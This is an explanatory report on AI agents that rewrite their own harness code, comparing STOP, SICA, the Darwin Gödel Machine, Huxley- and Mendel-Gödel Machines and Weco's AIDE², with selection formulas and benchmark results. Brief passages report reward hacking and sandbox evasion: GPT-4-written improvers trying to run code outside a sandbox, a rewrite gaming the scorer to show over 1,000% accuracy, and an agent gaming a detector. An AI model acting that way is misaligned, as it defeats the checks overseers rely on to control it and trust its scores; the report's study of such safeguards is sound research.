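# AI research agents that edit and keep their own code: what the experiments show and what they leave open

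## What it means for an agent to edit its own code

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that uses a language model to rewrite part of its own code, and its later versions run on the rewritten code. Researchers have built such agents since about 2024. In a typical experiment, the agent writes a new version of itself, a separate program tests that version on a set of tasks, and the new version stays in use if it scores well enough. In most of these experiments, the agent changes only the code around the language model, while the model, the tests and the rule for keeping versions stay as the researchers set them. Researchers don't yet know how far a system can improve while those parts stay fixed. The answer matters for the speed of AI development and for people's ability to control systems that change themselves.

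### The parts and the loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The model can't open a file or run a test itself, so it writes commands for other code, called the harness, to run. The harness also assembles the prompt, feeds the output of those commands back to the model, stores notes, checks results and determines when the run ends. An agent is a model plus its harness, able to take a series of actions towards a goal. A research agent runs experiments to improve code against a measured result, as engineers do when they tune a machine-learning system.

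Since the harness is ordinary code, an agent that can fix a bug in someone else's software can also work on its own. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Its coding agent starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool handles only whole files, so to change one line in a thousand-line file, the model has to write out all thousand lines again, which costs money and could introduce an error in any of them. A later version of the agent has an editing tool that can show a chosen range of lines and replace one string of text with another.

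The agent gets from the old tool to the new one in four steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent reads the logs of its earlier attempts at a benchmark (a set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring them) and suggests a feature that would have helped. It then receives its own suggestion as a programming job and writes the new tool, using the old one to do so. The result is a candidate.
2. **Run.** The candidate works through benchmark tasks, such as bugs in other people's code, with the new tool in its harness.
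3. **Score.** The evaluator, meaning the tests and the scoring code, counts how many tasks the candidate solved.
4. **Keep.** A rule decides what happens to the candidate. Under the simplest rule it replaces the incumbent, the best version so far, if it scores higher. Other systems store many versions in an archive, and new ones may branch from any of them.

The model is the same before and after. What has changed is how much it can get done with the same number of words.

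The "run" step contains a loop of its own, because the agent tries something on each task, reads the result and tries again. This is the inner loop. The process that rewrites the agent, tests it and decides whether to keep it is the outer loop. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, present AIDE², which applies the scheme to a research agent, and write the outer loop as

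a_k = a_out( a_<k , g(a_<k) )

Here a_k is the candidate at step k, a_<k is all the versions before it, g is the grade each version earned, and a_out is the agent that rewrites the code. The grade is the average score over T tasks, g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t(x_t), where x_t is agent a's solution to task t and r_t(x_t) is that solution's score.

In AIDE², the agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the grade comes from a private score on data it never sees. The selection benchmark is the set of tasks whose scores go into g. A held-out benchmark consists of tasks that were not used to decide which versions to keep, so a gain there is better evidence of a general improvement.

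### Whose code changes

The formula does not require a_out to be one of the agents it rewrites. Several quite different kinds of system use the same loop, and "self" describes some much more accurately than others.

In many cases the agent improves software that is not itself an agent. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, had a coding agent edit the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. The same changes made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. In this set-up, which Karpathy named autoresearch, a human writes the instructions and the agent tries to improve one metric. The agent may edit one file but not the scoring code, and each training run lasts five minutes.

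Autoresearch uses a language model to speed up the training of another language model, which, as Kahn points out, is different and much less sophisticated. Karpathy's agent ended the two days with the same harness and weights it had started with, so it did not improve itself. Similarly, AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms and mathematical constructions, evolves programs without changing the procedure that evolves them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically supplies.

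A setup one step closer to self-editing has a fixed agent redesign a different agent. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" read an archive of earlier designs, describe a new one, write it as a Python function and revise it twice to make sure it was novel. Their program then scored the new agent on a set of questions and added it to the archive. On a set of visual puzzles, this process ran for 25 rounds, with the meta agent using GPT-4 and the agents it wrote using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The meta agent stayed the same while its designs improved. None of the new agents could have replaced it, because they answered puzzles and exam questions and did not write agents. Hu and colleagues list applying the search to the meta agent itself as future work.

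In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves the coding tasks also edits its own repository, so a better editing tool helps it do both. The "self" here is the agent's code, which does not include the model. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, that code ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it rewrote itself and on o3-mini while it took the tests. Each rewrite creates a new agent and leaves the parent unchanged in the archive, so "lineage" would be a more exact word than "self".

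AIDE² fits less neatly. In its main run, the rewriting agent was a production system that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years, and it stayed the same throughout. The agents it rewrote descended from a simpler program with the same basic search design. Srikanth and colleagues tried one of the rewritten agents as the rewriter only in a separate experiment. They still call the whole process self-improvement, which is defensible if "self" covers a family of similar agents, but no agent in the main run edited its own code.

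A system could also change its own weights by writing a training script, running it, and continuing with the new model. Zhang and colleagues envision this for their framework but leave it to future work because training a large model takes so much computation. The "self" would then include the model, and one cycle could alter the system's knowledge and reasoning. A harness edit alters only the information and actions available to the same model. It is also text that a person can read and undo, unlike several billion new weights.

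This report focuses on agents that rewrite their own harness, including AIDE², and uses the other cases as comparisons. Self-modification here means a change that an agent, or a close copy of it, makes to its own harness and that later versions inherit.

"Recursive self-improvement" is a stronger term in its strict sense, which requires each improvement to also make the system better at producing the next one. According to the reference entry on the forum LessWrong, an agent that merely improves itself makes linear gains, while one that improves its ability to improve gains more from each step than from the last. The second claim may not hold, since the next improvement may also be harder to find. Srikanth and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Recursive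 Self-Improvement in AI*, take the stricter view that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

The editing tool helps the agent fix other people's bugs and plausibly helps it write its next tool, so it may count as a recursive improvement in the strict sense. A trick that helped with only one kind of benchmark task would raise the score just as well without making the next rewrite easier.

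### From proof to testing

The idea is much older than language models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and presumably machines better than itself. Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses us, so it doesn't explain how a lesser system would get there. It also doesn't explain how any system could tell that its new design is better.

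The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest possible answer to that last problem. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. The machine starts out with a part that acts in the world and a part that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms about its hardware, its own initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, and the ways in which its environment may react. Its aim is to maximize expected utility, typically the expected sum of all rewards r from the present moment t to the end of its life T:

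u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the state of the machine, including its code, and Env is the state of the environment. The proof searcher tries out pairs, each consisting of a rewrite and a proof, until it finds a proof that

u(make this rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

and then the machine makes the rewrite. The right-hand side is worth more than it seems. Leaving the code as it is means that the search goes on, so its value already includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later. A proof of the inequality thus shows that waiting for something better is not worth it. No part of the program is exempt. The machine may replace its proof searcher and even its utility function, provided that the change is an improvement by the old utility function.

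Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that the machine can still work in an uncertain world. Its axioms can include probability theory, and it needs to prove only which of two expected values is larger, without computing either. For instance, it may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine is worthwhile without knowing the exact benefit.

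An agent built on a language model lacks the axioms it would need even to begin such a proof. In the editing tool example, it would have to prove that its particular model will solve more bugs on average with string replacement than with whole-file editing. That requires a formal description of the model, but Zhang and colleagues used models through the providers' online interfaces, so their agent had no access to the weights. The weights would provide the description, since a neural network is just arithmetic, but nobody knows how to derive from them what the model will do with an unfamiliar tool. The proof would also need a formal account of the bugs the agent will meet. Zhang and colleagues note that a testing tool that works well in one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A more powerful theorem prover would not remove this difficulty, because the premises are missing.

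Running the new version on a few dozen bugs and counting the successes is easier than proving that it is better. Schmidhuber and his co-workers had already used testing in the 1990s, when they built learning programs that modified themselves. Their success-story algorithm periodically undid modifications that had not led to faster gains in reward. He considered the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory, but in practice the field went back to testing. Zhang and colleagues kept the Gödel machine's name but dropped its requirement for proof.

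Replacing proof with test scores weakens the guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber's proof covers the effect of a rewrite on all later rewrites, as far as the axioms are true, while a score covers only the tasks in the test and is partly due to luck. A Gödel machine can also leave everything open to change, because every change must meet the proof requirement. An agent that keeps whatever scores well has no such protection, and this shapes the design of nearly all these experiments. If the agent could edit the scoring code, it could raise its score without getting better at anything. That would be an extreme form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

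So the researchers put the evaluator, and much else, out of the agent's reach. The separation is not always complete. The final AIDE² agent contained a patch to one task's scoring script, though the patch repaired a fault. The table shows the usual division, with details from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and AIDE².

| Part | Usual status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Editable | Prompts, tools, memory and workflow. In AIDE² also the policy for choosing which solution to work on next |
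| Model | Fixed | Frozen weights. The researchers choose which model does the rewriting and which one takes the tests |
| Tasks | Fixed | DGM: programming benchmarks. AIDE²: machine-learning, algorithm-design and harness-engineering tasks |
| Evaluator | Fixed | DGM: the benchmarks' own tests. AIDE²: private scores on data hidden from the agent |
| Selection rule | Fixed | DGM: an archive of versions that can still edit code, and a set formula for choosing parents. AIDE²: the highest grade so far wins |
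| Budget | Fixed | DGM: a time limit on each run. AIDE²: a dollar limit per task, covering both model use and the running of code |
| Sandbox | Fixed | DGM: an isolated environment with limited network access and no way to modify the host computer |

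## Coding agents that rewrite themselves, and how they choose which version to build on

An agent that keeps rewriting its own code produces many versions, so it needs a rule for choosing which one to rewrite next. Since 2023, researchers have tried several rules, including picking the version with the highest score. Their results suggest that a version's own score is a weak guide to how good the versions descended from it will be.

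### Building on the latest or the best version

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one of the first systems of this kind. It rewrites a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiment) for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself:

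I_t = I_{t−1}( û , I_{t−1} , L )

Here L is the language model, I_t is the improver after t rounds, and û is the score for improvers:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u( I(u, S, L) )

D is a set of ordinary tasks, each with a starting solution S and a scoring function u, so an improver earns a high score by making other programs better. Zelikman and colleagues assume that such an improver will also tend to be good at improving itself, though they note this need not hold in every round.

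Their main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the right labels for new strings. Averaged over five runs, the score on new puzzles rose during the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, unchanged, on five other tasks. The score on random logic puzzles was 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original improver, but on a problem about where to place facilities it was only 22.1%, compared with 20.6%.

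Unlike most of its successors, STOP let GPT-4 rewrite the code that chooses among candidate rewrites, because that code is part of the improver. After ten rounds, one improver kept its three best attempts instead of one and varied the randomness of the model's responses. GPT-4 also wrote improvers that bypassed their limits. In 0.42% of 10,000 rewrites, it tried to run code outside a sandbox, and where its comments mentioned the change, they cited efficiency or a similar reason. Another rewrite reached an "accuracy" of over 1,000% because it returned its predictions in a format that the scoring code miscounted.

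Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed replacing random text in a program, which does little harm to a short solution but ruins a longer one such as the improver. STOP carries only one improver from each round to the next, so a bad rewrite can damage all later versions.

STOP's improver could not do general software work. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to a full coding agent called SICA, which can open files, run commands and hand parts of a job to sub-agents. SICA avoids STOP's problem by storing every version and always letting the best one so far write the next. "Best" means the highest value of

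U = 0.5 p + 0.25 (1 − min(1, c/$10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, t/300 s))

where p is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, c is the cost per problem and t is the time taken. If the agent runs out of time on a problem, its value for that problem is halved. Under this formula, ten extra percentage points on the benchmark are worth as much as saving $2 or one minute per problem.

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds, mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a cost of about $7,000. One of their four benchmarks was a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects in which hidden tests check the agent's fix. SICA's score on the sample rose unevenly from 17% to a high of 53% after round 14. It was 47% after round 9 but 27% after round 13. Gains on the other benchmarks were smaller. On competition-style programming problems, for example, the score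 rose from 65% to 71%.

The rise from 17% to 53% probably overstates how much SICA's problem-solving improved. The agent had five minutes per problem, and its first version could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster and cheaper editing, which matters less under the benchmark's usual rules. In a second experiment, on mathematics and science questions, the agent hardly improved. The reasoning model it called, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself, while the first version of the whole agent averaged 76%. The harness had little to add there and may even have made the model perform worse.

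Robeyns and colleagues also found that when the first few rewrites centered on an unhelpful idea, such as caching open files, later rewrites tended to be variations on it. Always building on the best version doesn't prevent this, since all new versions come from the same narrow lineage.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version that still works and lets new ones branch from any of them. To produce one new agent, it goes through these steps:

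1. A formula picks a parent from the archive, with some randomness.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It also sees the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a programming job.
3. The parent carries out the job on its own code repository, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140, for a total of 200.
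5. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agent therefore writes its own changes but doesn't diagnose its own failures. Zhang and colleagues gave that job to o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do it. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, its proposal could include the answer to a particular task. Its instructions forbid proposals specific to one task, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they read the logs and code changes. In a separate experiment, however, one of the agents gamed a detector.

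The main run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 80 iterations and took about two weeks. It cost roughly $22,000, largely because testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. The best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. OpenHands, a hand-built open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare versions, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark score is the better estimate because the 50 tasks were used in choosing the best agent.

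Besides the new editing tool, the agent gained a check on which files a proposed fix changes. If the fix is empty or touches only test files, the agent resets the project and starts again, for up to three attempts. After later changes, the agent wrote several fixes and used a model to choose the best one. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the system, also mentions a record of the agent's past attempts and why they failed.

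These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026, when the top score was 80.9%. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. Every frontier model they checked could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Four of OpenAI's example tasks are among the 200 in the DGM experiment. DataNorth's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* reports that a new model had reached 96.0% on the benchmark by July 2026.

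A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of what coding agents can do today. The comparison between the first and last DGM agents is more reliable, because both used the same model on the same tasks. Any solutions the model had memorized were also available to the first agent.

### Why a weaker version can be worth keeping

The formula in step 1 gives each version in the archive a weight:

w = s · h, with s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

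Here α is the version's score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A version's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The factor s increases with α, most steeply around 50%. The factor h is larger when n is small, so a version with few such children is more likely to be chosen.

A version that scores 50% and has four working children has an s of 0.5 and an h of 1/5, so its weight is 0.100. A version that scores 30% and has no children has an s of 0.119 and an h of 1, so its weight is 0.119. If these were the only two in the archive, the program would choose the weaker one about 54% of the time (0.119/0.219). If the stronger version had only three working children, its weight would be 0.125, slightly higher than the weaker one's. The formula thus favors a good version until it has several working children, then favors less explored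 ones. Children that can no longer edit code don't count against the parent, and only a version with a perfect score has no chance of being chosen.

A version that scores poorly may still contain a useful idea that was poorly implemented. A tool for editing single lines, for example, could cause more errors than it prevents if the implementation is clumsy. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature led to very different scores. An archive lets a later agent repair a poor implementation, or return to the parent and try another. Always building on the best version would have excluded two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, which scored lower than their own parents.

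To test whether the archive matters, Zhang and colleagues replaced the selection rule and ran the system again:

| Rule for choosing the parent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Any version in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working version, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The bottom row is weaker evidence for an archive than it appears, because it compares the full DGM with a poor alternative. Without an archive, the system moves on to each new working version even if it is much worse than the last, so it can lose whatever it has gained. Always choosing the best version, which resembles SICA's rule, is a better alternative. It scored about ten points below the full DGM on SWE-bench Verified and eight points below on Polyglot.

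Chance could account for some of that gap. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the simpler rule's 30.0% is well outside the range they saw. They report no such repeats for the simpler rule or for SWE-bench Verified. Higher spending may also have contributed, since the full run cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on the run without an archive. Still, the rules finished in the same order on both benchmarks, which makes it fairly likely that branching from weaker versions helped.

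### Judging a version by its descendants

The DGM's formula gives weaker versions a chance but can't identify which of them are promising. It still favors high-scoring versions, on the assumption that they will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. For each version in a finished run, it compared the number that had guided the search with the best score that any of the version's descendants reached. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.28 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

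The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead ranks a version by the results of its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up the passed and failed tests in the clade and takes the share that passed:

(passes in the clade) / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose version A passes 5 out of 10 tests, and its two children pass 3 out of 10 each. Together, A and its children (its clade) have passed 11 out of 30, or 37%. Version B passes 4 out of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 7, so its clade has passed 17 out of 30, or 57%. A rule based on individual scores would rank A higher, while HGM ranks B higher. Pooling results also makes better use of expensive tests, because each result counts towards the ranking of every ancestor.

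The HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to rewrite. It draws a random number for each version from a distribution centred close to that version's share, and rewrites the version with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the version's clade has had few tests, so a little-tested version sometimes beats the one with the highest share. As the budget runs out, the program narrows all the distributions and concentrates on the versions that look best.

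The HGM also tests new versions differently from the DGM, which gives each working child a fixed batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. The HGM runs one test at a time and chooses which version to test by a similar random draw, based on each version's own results. It creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 versions, compared with only 13 if each version were tested 60 times.

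Wang and colleagues connect their ranking to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a theorem. They define the value of a version as the expected score of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search. A program with access to the exact value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget, and every rewrite uses one unit of it. The HGM can only estimate this value, using the average of past results as a stand-in for the best future result, so the theorem gives a reason to look at descendants but doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right.

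The clade's record predicted later success better than individual scores did. On the SWE-bench tasks, its correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 when predictions based on more tests were given more weight. Wang and colleagues had removed the results that would have made the prediction circular. When all predictions counted equally, the HGM's advantage on these tasks was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM. On Polyglot, the HGM was clearly ahead by either measure.

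The resulting agents differed less. All three systems began with the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and had a budget of 800 tests. The HGM's best agent reached 56.7%, solving two more tasks than the DGM's best, which reached 53.3%. SICA's best reached 50.0%, though its run broke down after 360 tests.

The HGM's advantage in computing time was much larger. It used 517 processor-hours against the DGM's 1,231 on SWE-bench Verified, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of this saving comes from better scheduling rather than from the clade ranking, since a processor that finishes one job immediately starts another. In a longer run, with 8,000 tests drawn from all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the HGM improved an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. This is firmer evidence that the loop works on a stronger starting agent, but Wang and colleagues did not run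 the DGM at that scale for comparison.

Several later systems try to reduce testing further. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare versions before any test has finished. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a way to score code edits before running them. On short programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method matched both a form of Huxley-Gödel selection and a rule based only on the parent's success rate. The choice of rule may matter little when the tasks are easy for the model. However, the experiment doesn't test the clade idea, because its form of Huxley-Gödel selection used each version's own results and not those of its descendants.

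### Comparing several attempts before editing

A good choice of parent is wasted if the rewrite fixes the wrong thing. In the DGM and the HGM, each rewrite starts from a single failed attempt at a single task, and one failure can have many explanations. The agent may have a faulty search tool, or the bug report may have been unusually vague. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the HGM's method of choosing parents but give the agent more evidence before it edits its code. Their system (MGM) has three kinds of rewrite:

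- Clonal mutation uses one failed attempt, as before.
- Reaction-norm mutation shows the agent its own attempts at two different tasks and asks for a pattern behind them. If it lost track of the relevant file both times, the cause is probably in the harness.
- Cross-lineage hybridization shows the agent how a version from another branch handled a task that it failed itself. The agent has to work out what the other version did better and write its own equivalent. It does not copy the other version's code.

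The program chooses at random among the kinds for which it has suitable records. It tends to give agents tasks that another version has already failed, so that it can compare across branches. The comparisons need no extra tests because the archive holds the logs.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. An agent that sees only this failure and picks a part at random has a one-in-ten chance of picking the faulty one. If the agent also sees a second task fail because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three. In their simulations, a higher chance of a successful fix led to faster progress, and without this advantage the MGM did about as well as the HGM. But the simulations assumed the size of the advantage, so only experiments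 with real agents can show whether a language model draws the right conclusion from two logs.

In those experiments, the MGM and the HGM started from the same agent, running on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had 200 tests and 24 rewrites. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% with the MGM and to 73.3% with the HGM, a difference of three tasks. On a Polyglot subset of similar size, it rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with the MGM and to 77.9% with the HGM. The two systems took about the same time, and the different kinds of rewrite used similar amounts of text, so the MGM's higher scores did not come from using more of either.

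The Polyglot result is the largest gain among these systems, but it is hard to attribute to either kind of comparison. When Liu and colleagues removed reaction-norm mutation, the score fell from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing hybridization lowered it to 74.6%. The HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9%, so each kind of comparison alone did about as well as none. The two may be much more useful together than apart, or a run of only 24 rewrites may depend heavily on luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experimental costs limited how many independent runs they could report.

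## A research agent rewritten for eight days: the AIDE² experiment

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors score an agent by how many programming problems it solves. This assumes that an agent that solves more problems will also be better at rewriting agents. AIDE² depends less on this assumption because its tasks are closer to the job of rewriting an agent. In each task, the agent writes code to score as highly as possible, running experiments to find out what works.

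Weco AI chose between versions using three kinds of task. In machine-learning engineering, the agent writes a program that trains a model, and the score depends on the model's predictions. In heuristic algorithm design, it writes a program that looks for a good answer to a problem too large to solve exactly, such as planning delivery routes. In harness engineering, it does what the outer loop does on a smaller scale, so a version that does well has some of the skill needed to rewrite an agent.

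On SWE-bench Verified, the agent submits one fix, which either passes the hidden tests or fails them. On a research task, the score can nearly always go a little higher, so the agent tries dozens or hundreds of solutions. After each attempt it must decide which solution to work on next, and many of the changes AIDE² made to its agents concern that decision.

### How the agent works on one task

AIDE, the research agent that Weco set out to improve, is both a research project and a commercial product. *Weco AI*, a company profile by AI Engineer, mentions customers who use Weco's platform to detect fraud and speed up code for graphics chips. AIDE searches a tree of programs, where each node is a program linked to the earlier one it modifies.

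Suppose the task is to predict which of a phone company's customers will cancel their contracts. The agent prompts its language model for a complete program, called a draft, and runs it. The draft predicts 71% of cases correctly. The agent then requests an improved version, which reaches 74%. A third program crashes. The agent can now request a repair, go back to the second program, or request a new draft, which starts a separate branch of the tree.

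The percentages in this example are public scores, which the agent sees after every run. In the simplest design, the agent submits

x_t = the program with the highest public score that it found on task t before the budget ran out

The evaluator then runs x_t on data about other customers to get the private score.

### How the outer loop grades a version

A version's grade, g(a), is its average private score on the selection benchmark. If a* is the incumbent and a_k is the candidate at step k, the rule for keeping a rewrite is

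a_k replaces a* if g(a_k) > g(a*)

In AIDE², a rewrite replaces the current version only if it gets a higher grade, so the next rewrite always builds on the version with the highest grade. This is the simplest selection rule researchers have tried. Zhang and colleagues found that a rule of this kind did worse than an archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. AIDE² may suffer less from it because the agent that writes the rewrites also receives the earlier versions and their grades, so it can return to an idea from a rejected version without building on that version's code.

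The hidden score prevents a version from winning merely by raising the public score. If an agent writes 200 programs that predict cancellations equally well, one of them will still have the highest public score by luck. A version that produces many such variations will therefore look better on the public data without predicting any better. So will a version that adjusts its programs to peculiarities of the public data. Srikanth and colleagues found that about a quarter of the graded rewrites rejected in three runs of the loop had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores would have kept them.

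However, the private score is hidden only from the agent that works on the tasks. The rewriting agent sees this score, so after many rounds its changes could become tailored to the selection benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also ran their best agents on held-out benchmarks.

The dollar limit on each task rules out another kind of false progress, in which a version scores higher because it spends more. A version of AIDE could write several solutions and have a model choose among them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did with its fixes, but every extra call to the model would leave less money for trying other solutions. The change would raise the grade only if it helped more than the attempts it replaced. A version that spends less on each attempt can make more of them, which can also raise the grade. The sums are small; in later tests on machine-learning competitions and algorithm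 contests with the same model, Srikanth and colleagues allowed $5 per run.

### The agents and models in the experiment

The run started from AIDE₀, a pared-down agent with the basic tree search. Each later version is numbered by the step at which it appeared, so AIDE₈₅ is the candidate from step 85.

AIDE_human, Weco's production agent, wrote all the rewrites in the main run and was also the baseline for the new agents. On FML-Bench, a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks, it scored higher than six other agents, including Karpathy's autoresearch and the original AIDE. The differences between the leading agents' scores were small compared with the variation between runs, and Srikanth and colleagues left out the agent built by the benchmark's creators. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that Weco chose a weak baseline.

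The two loops used different language models. AIDE_human used Claude Opus 4.7, a large model from Anthropic, to write the rewrites. Every version under test ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model from Google. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software consultancy's summary of Weco's July 14 post announcing the experiment, explains that the cheaper model matched larger ones on these tasks and allowed many more attempts for the same money. Weco's full paper followed in September and revised several of the July figures.

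Since all the versions used the same model, any real difference between their grades must come from the harness. But the ideas for the harness came from a stronger model, working inside an agent that people had spent two years refining. Any improvement in AIDE₀'s descendants therefore comes partly from the skill of AIDE_human and Claude Opus 4.7. This affects how far the run counts as recursive.

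### The main run and two repeats

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention and produced 99 proposals, about one every two hours. The loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. After the first two, each accepted rewrite came 8 to 22 steps after the previous one. None of the last 14 proposals improved on AIDE₈₅.

The loop raised the grade from 0.703 for its starting agent, AIDE₀, to 0.778 for AIDE₈₅. The production agent, AIDE_human, scored 0.749 on the same tasks, which is 0.046 above AIDE₀ and 0.029 below AIDE₈₅.

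That comparison is biased toward AIDE₈₅. The loop had kept AIDE₈₅ and its ancestors because of their grades on these same tasks, and since the grades are noisy, the winning version was probably somewhat lucky too. Weco's engineers also had to make their agent work with the product's existing features and the company's infrastructure, whereas the loop could make any change that raised the grade. The held-out benchmarks, on which AIDE₈₅ matched or beat AIDE_human, are a fairer comparison.

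The agent that wrote every rewrite was itself the product of two years of tuning by expert engineers. Noqta leaves this out when it presents the result as eight days of autonomous work beating those two years. The experiment shows that a good research agent can find further improvements to agents of its own kind much faster than people had been making them. It can't show how fast the loop would have advanced without the engineers' agent.

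Srikanth and colleagues ran the loop two more times. These runs ended with two and four accepted rewrites, compared with seven in the run that produced AIDE₈₅. The spread suggests that the course of a run depends a good deal on chance, though the number of accepted rewrites is a crude measure, because one large improvement can be worth more than several small ones.

### How AIDE₈₅ chooses what to work on

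AIDE₀ nearly always works on the solution with the highest score. This is efficient as long as that solution can still improve, but the agent has no way of deciding when to try something else. Srikanth and colleagues traced the first 60 programs it wrote for one algorithm-design task outside the selection benchmark, and nearly all descended from a single draft. If that draft took the wrong approach, the agent used most of its budget refining it.

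AIDE₈₅ groups its solutions by five drafting strategies: conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist and robust simple. Each draft takes the label of the strategy used to write it, and improved versions keep that label. At each step the agent chooses a strategy, then works on the best solution with that label.

The choice of strategy is an example of what mathematicians call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. AIDE₈₅ usually makes the choice with a standard rule called UCB1. In its textbook form, the rule gives each option the value

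m + √(2 ln N / n)

and picks the option with the highest value. Here m is the option's average result so far, n is the number of times the gambler has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all options together. The second term is a bonus for options with few tries, whose true quality is still uncertain.

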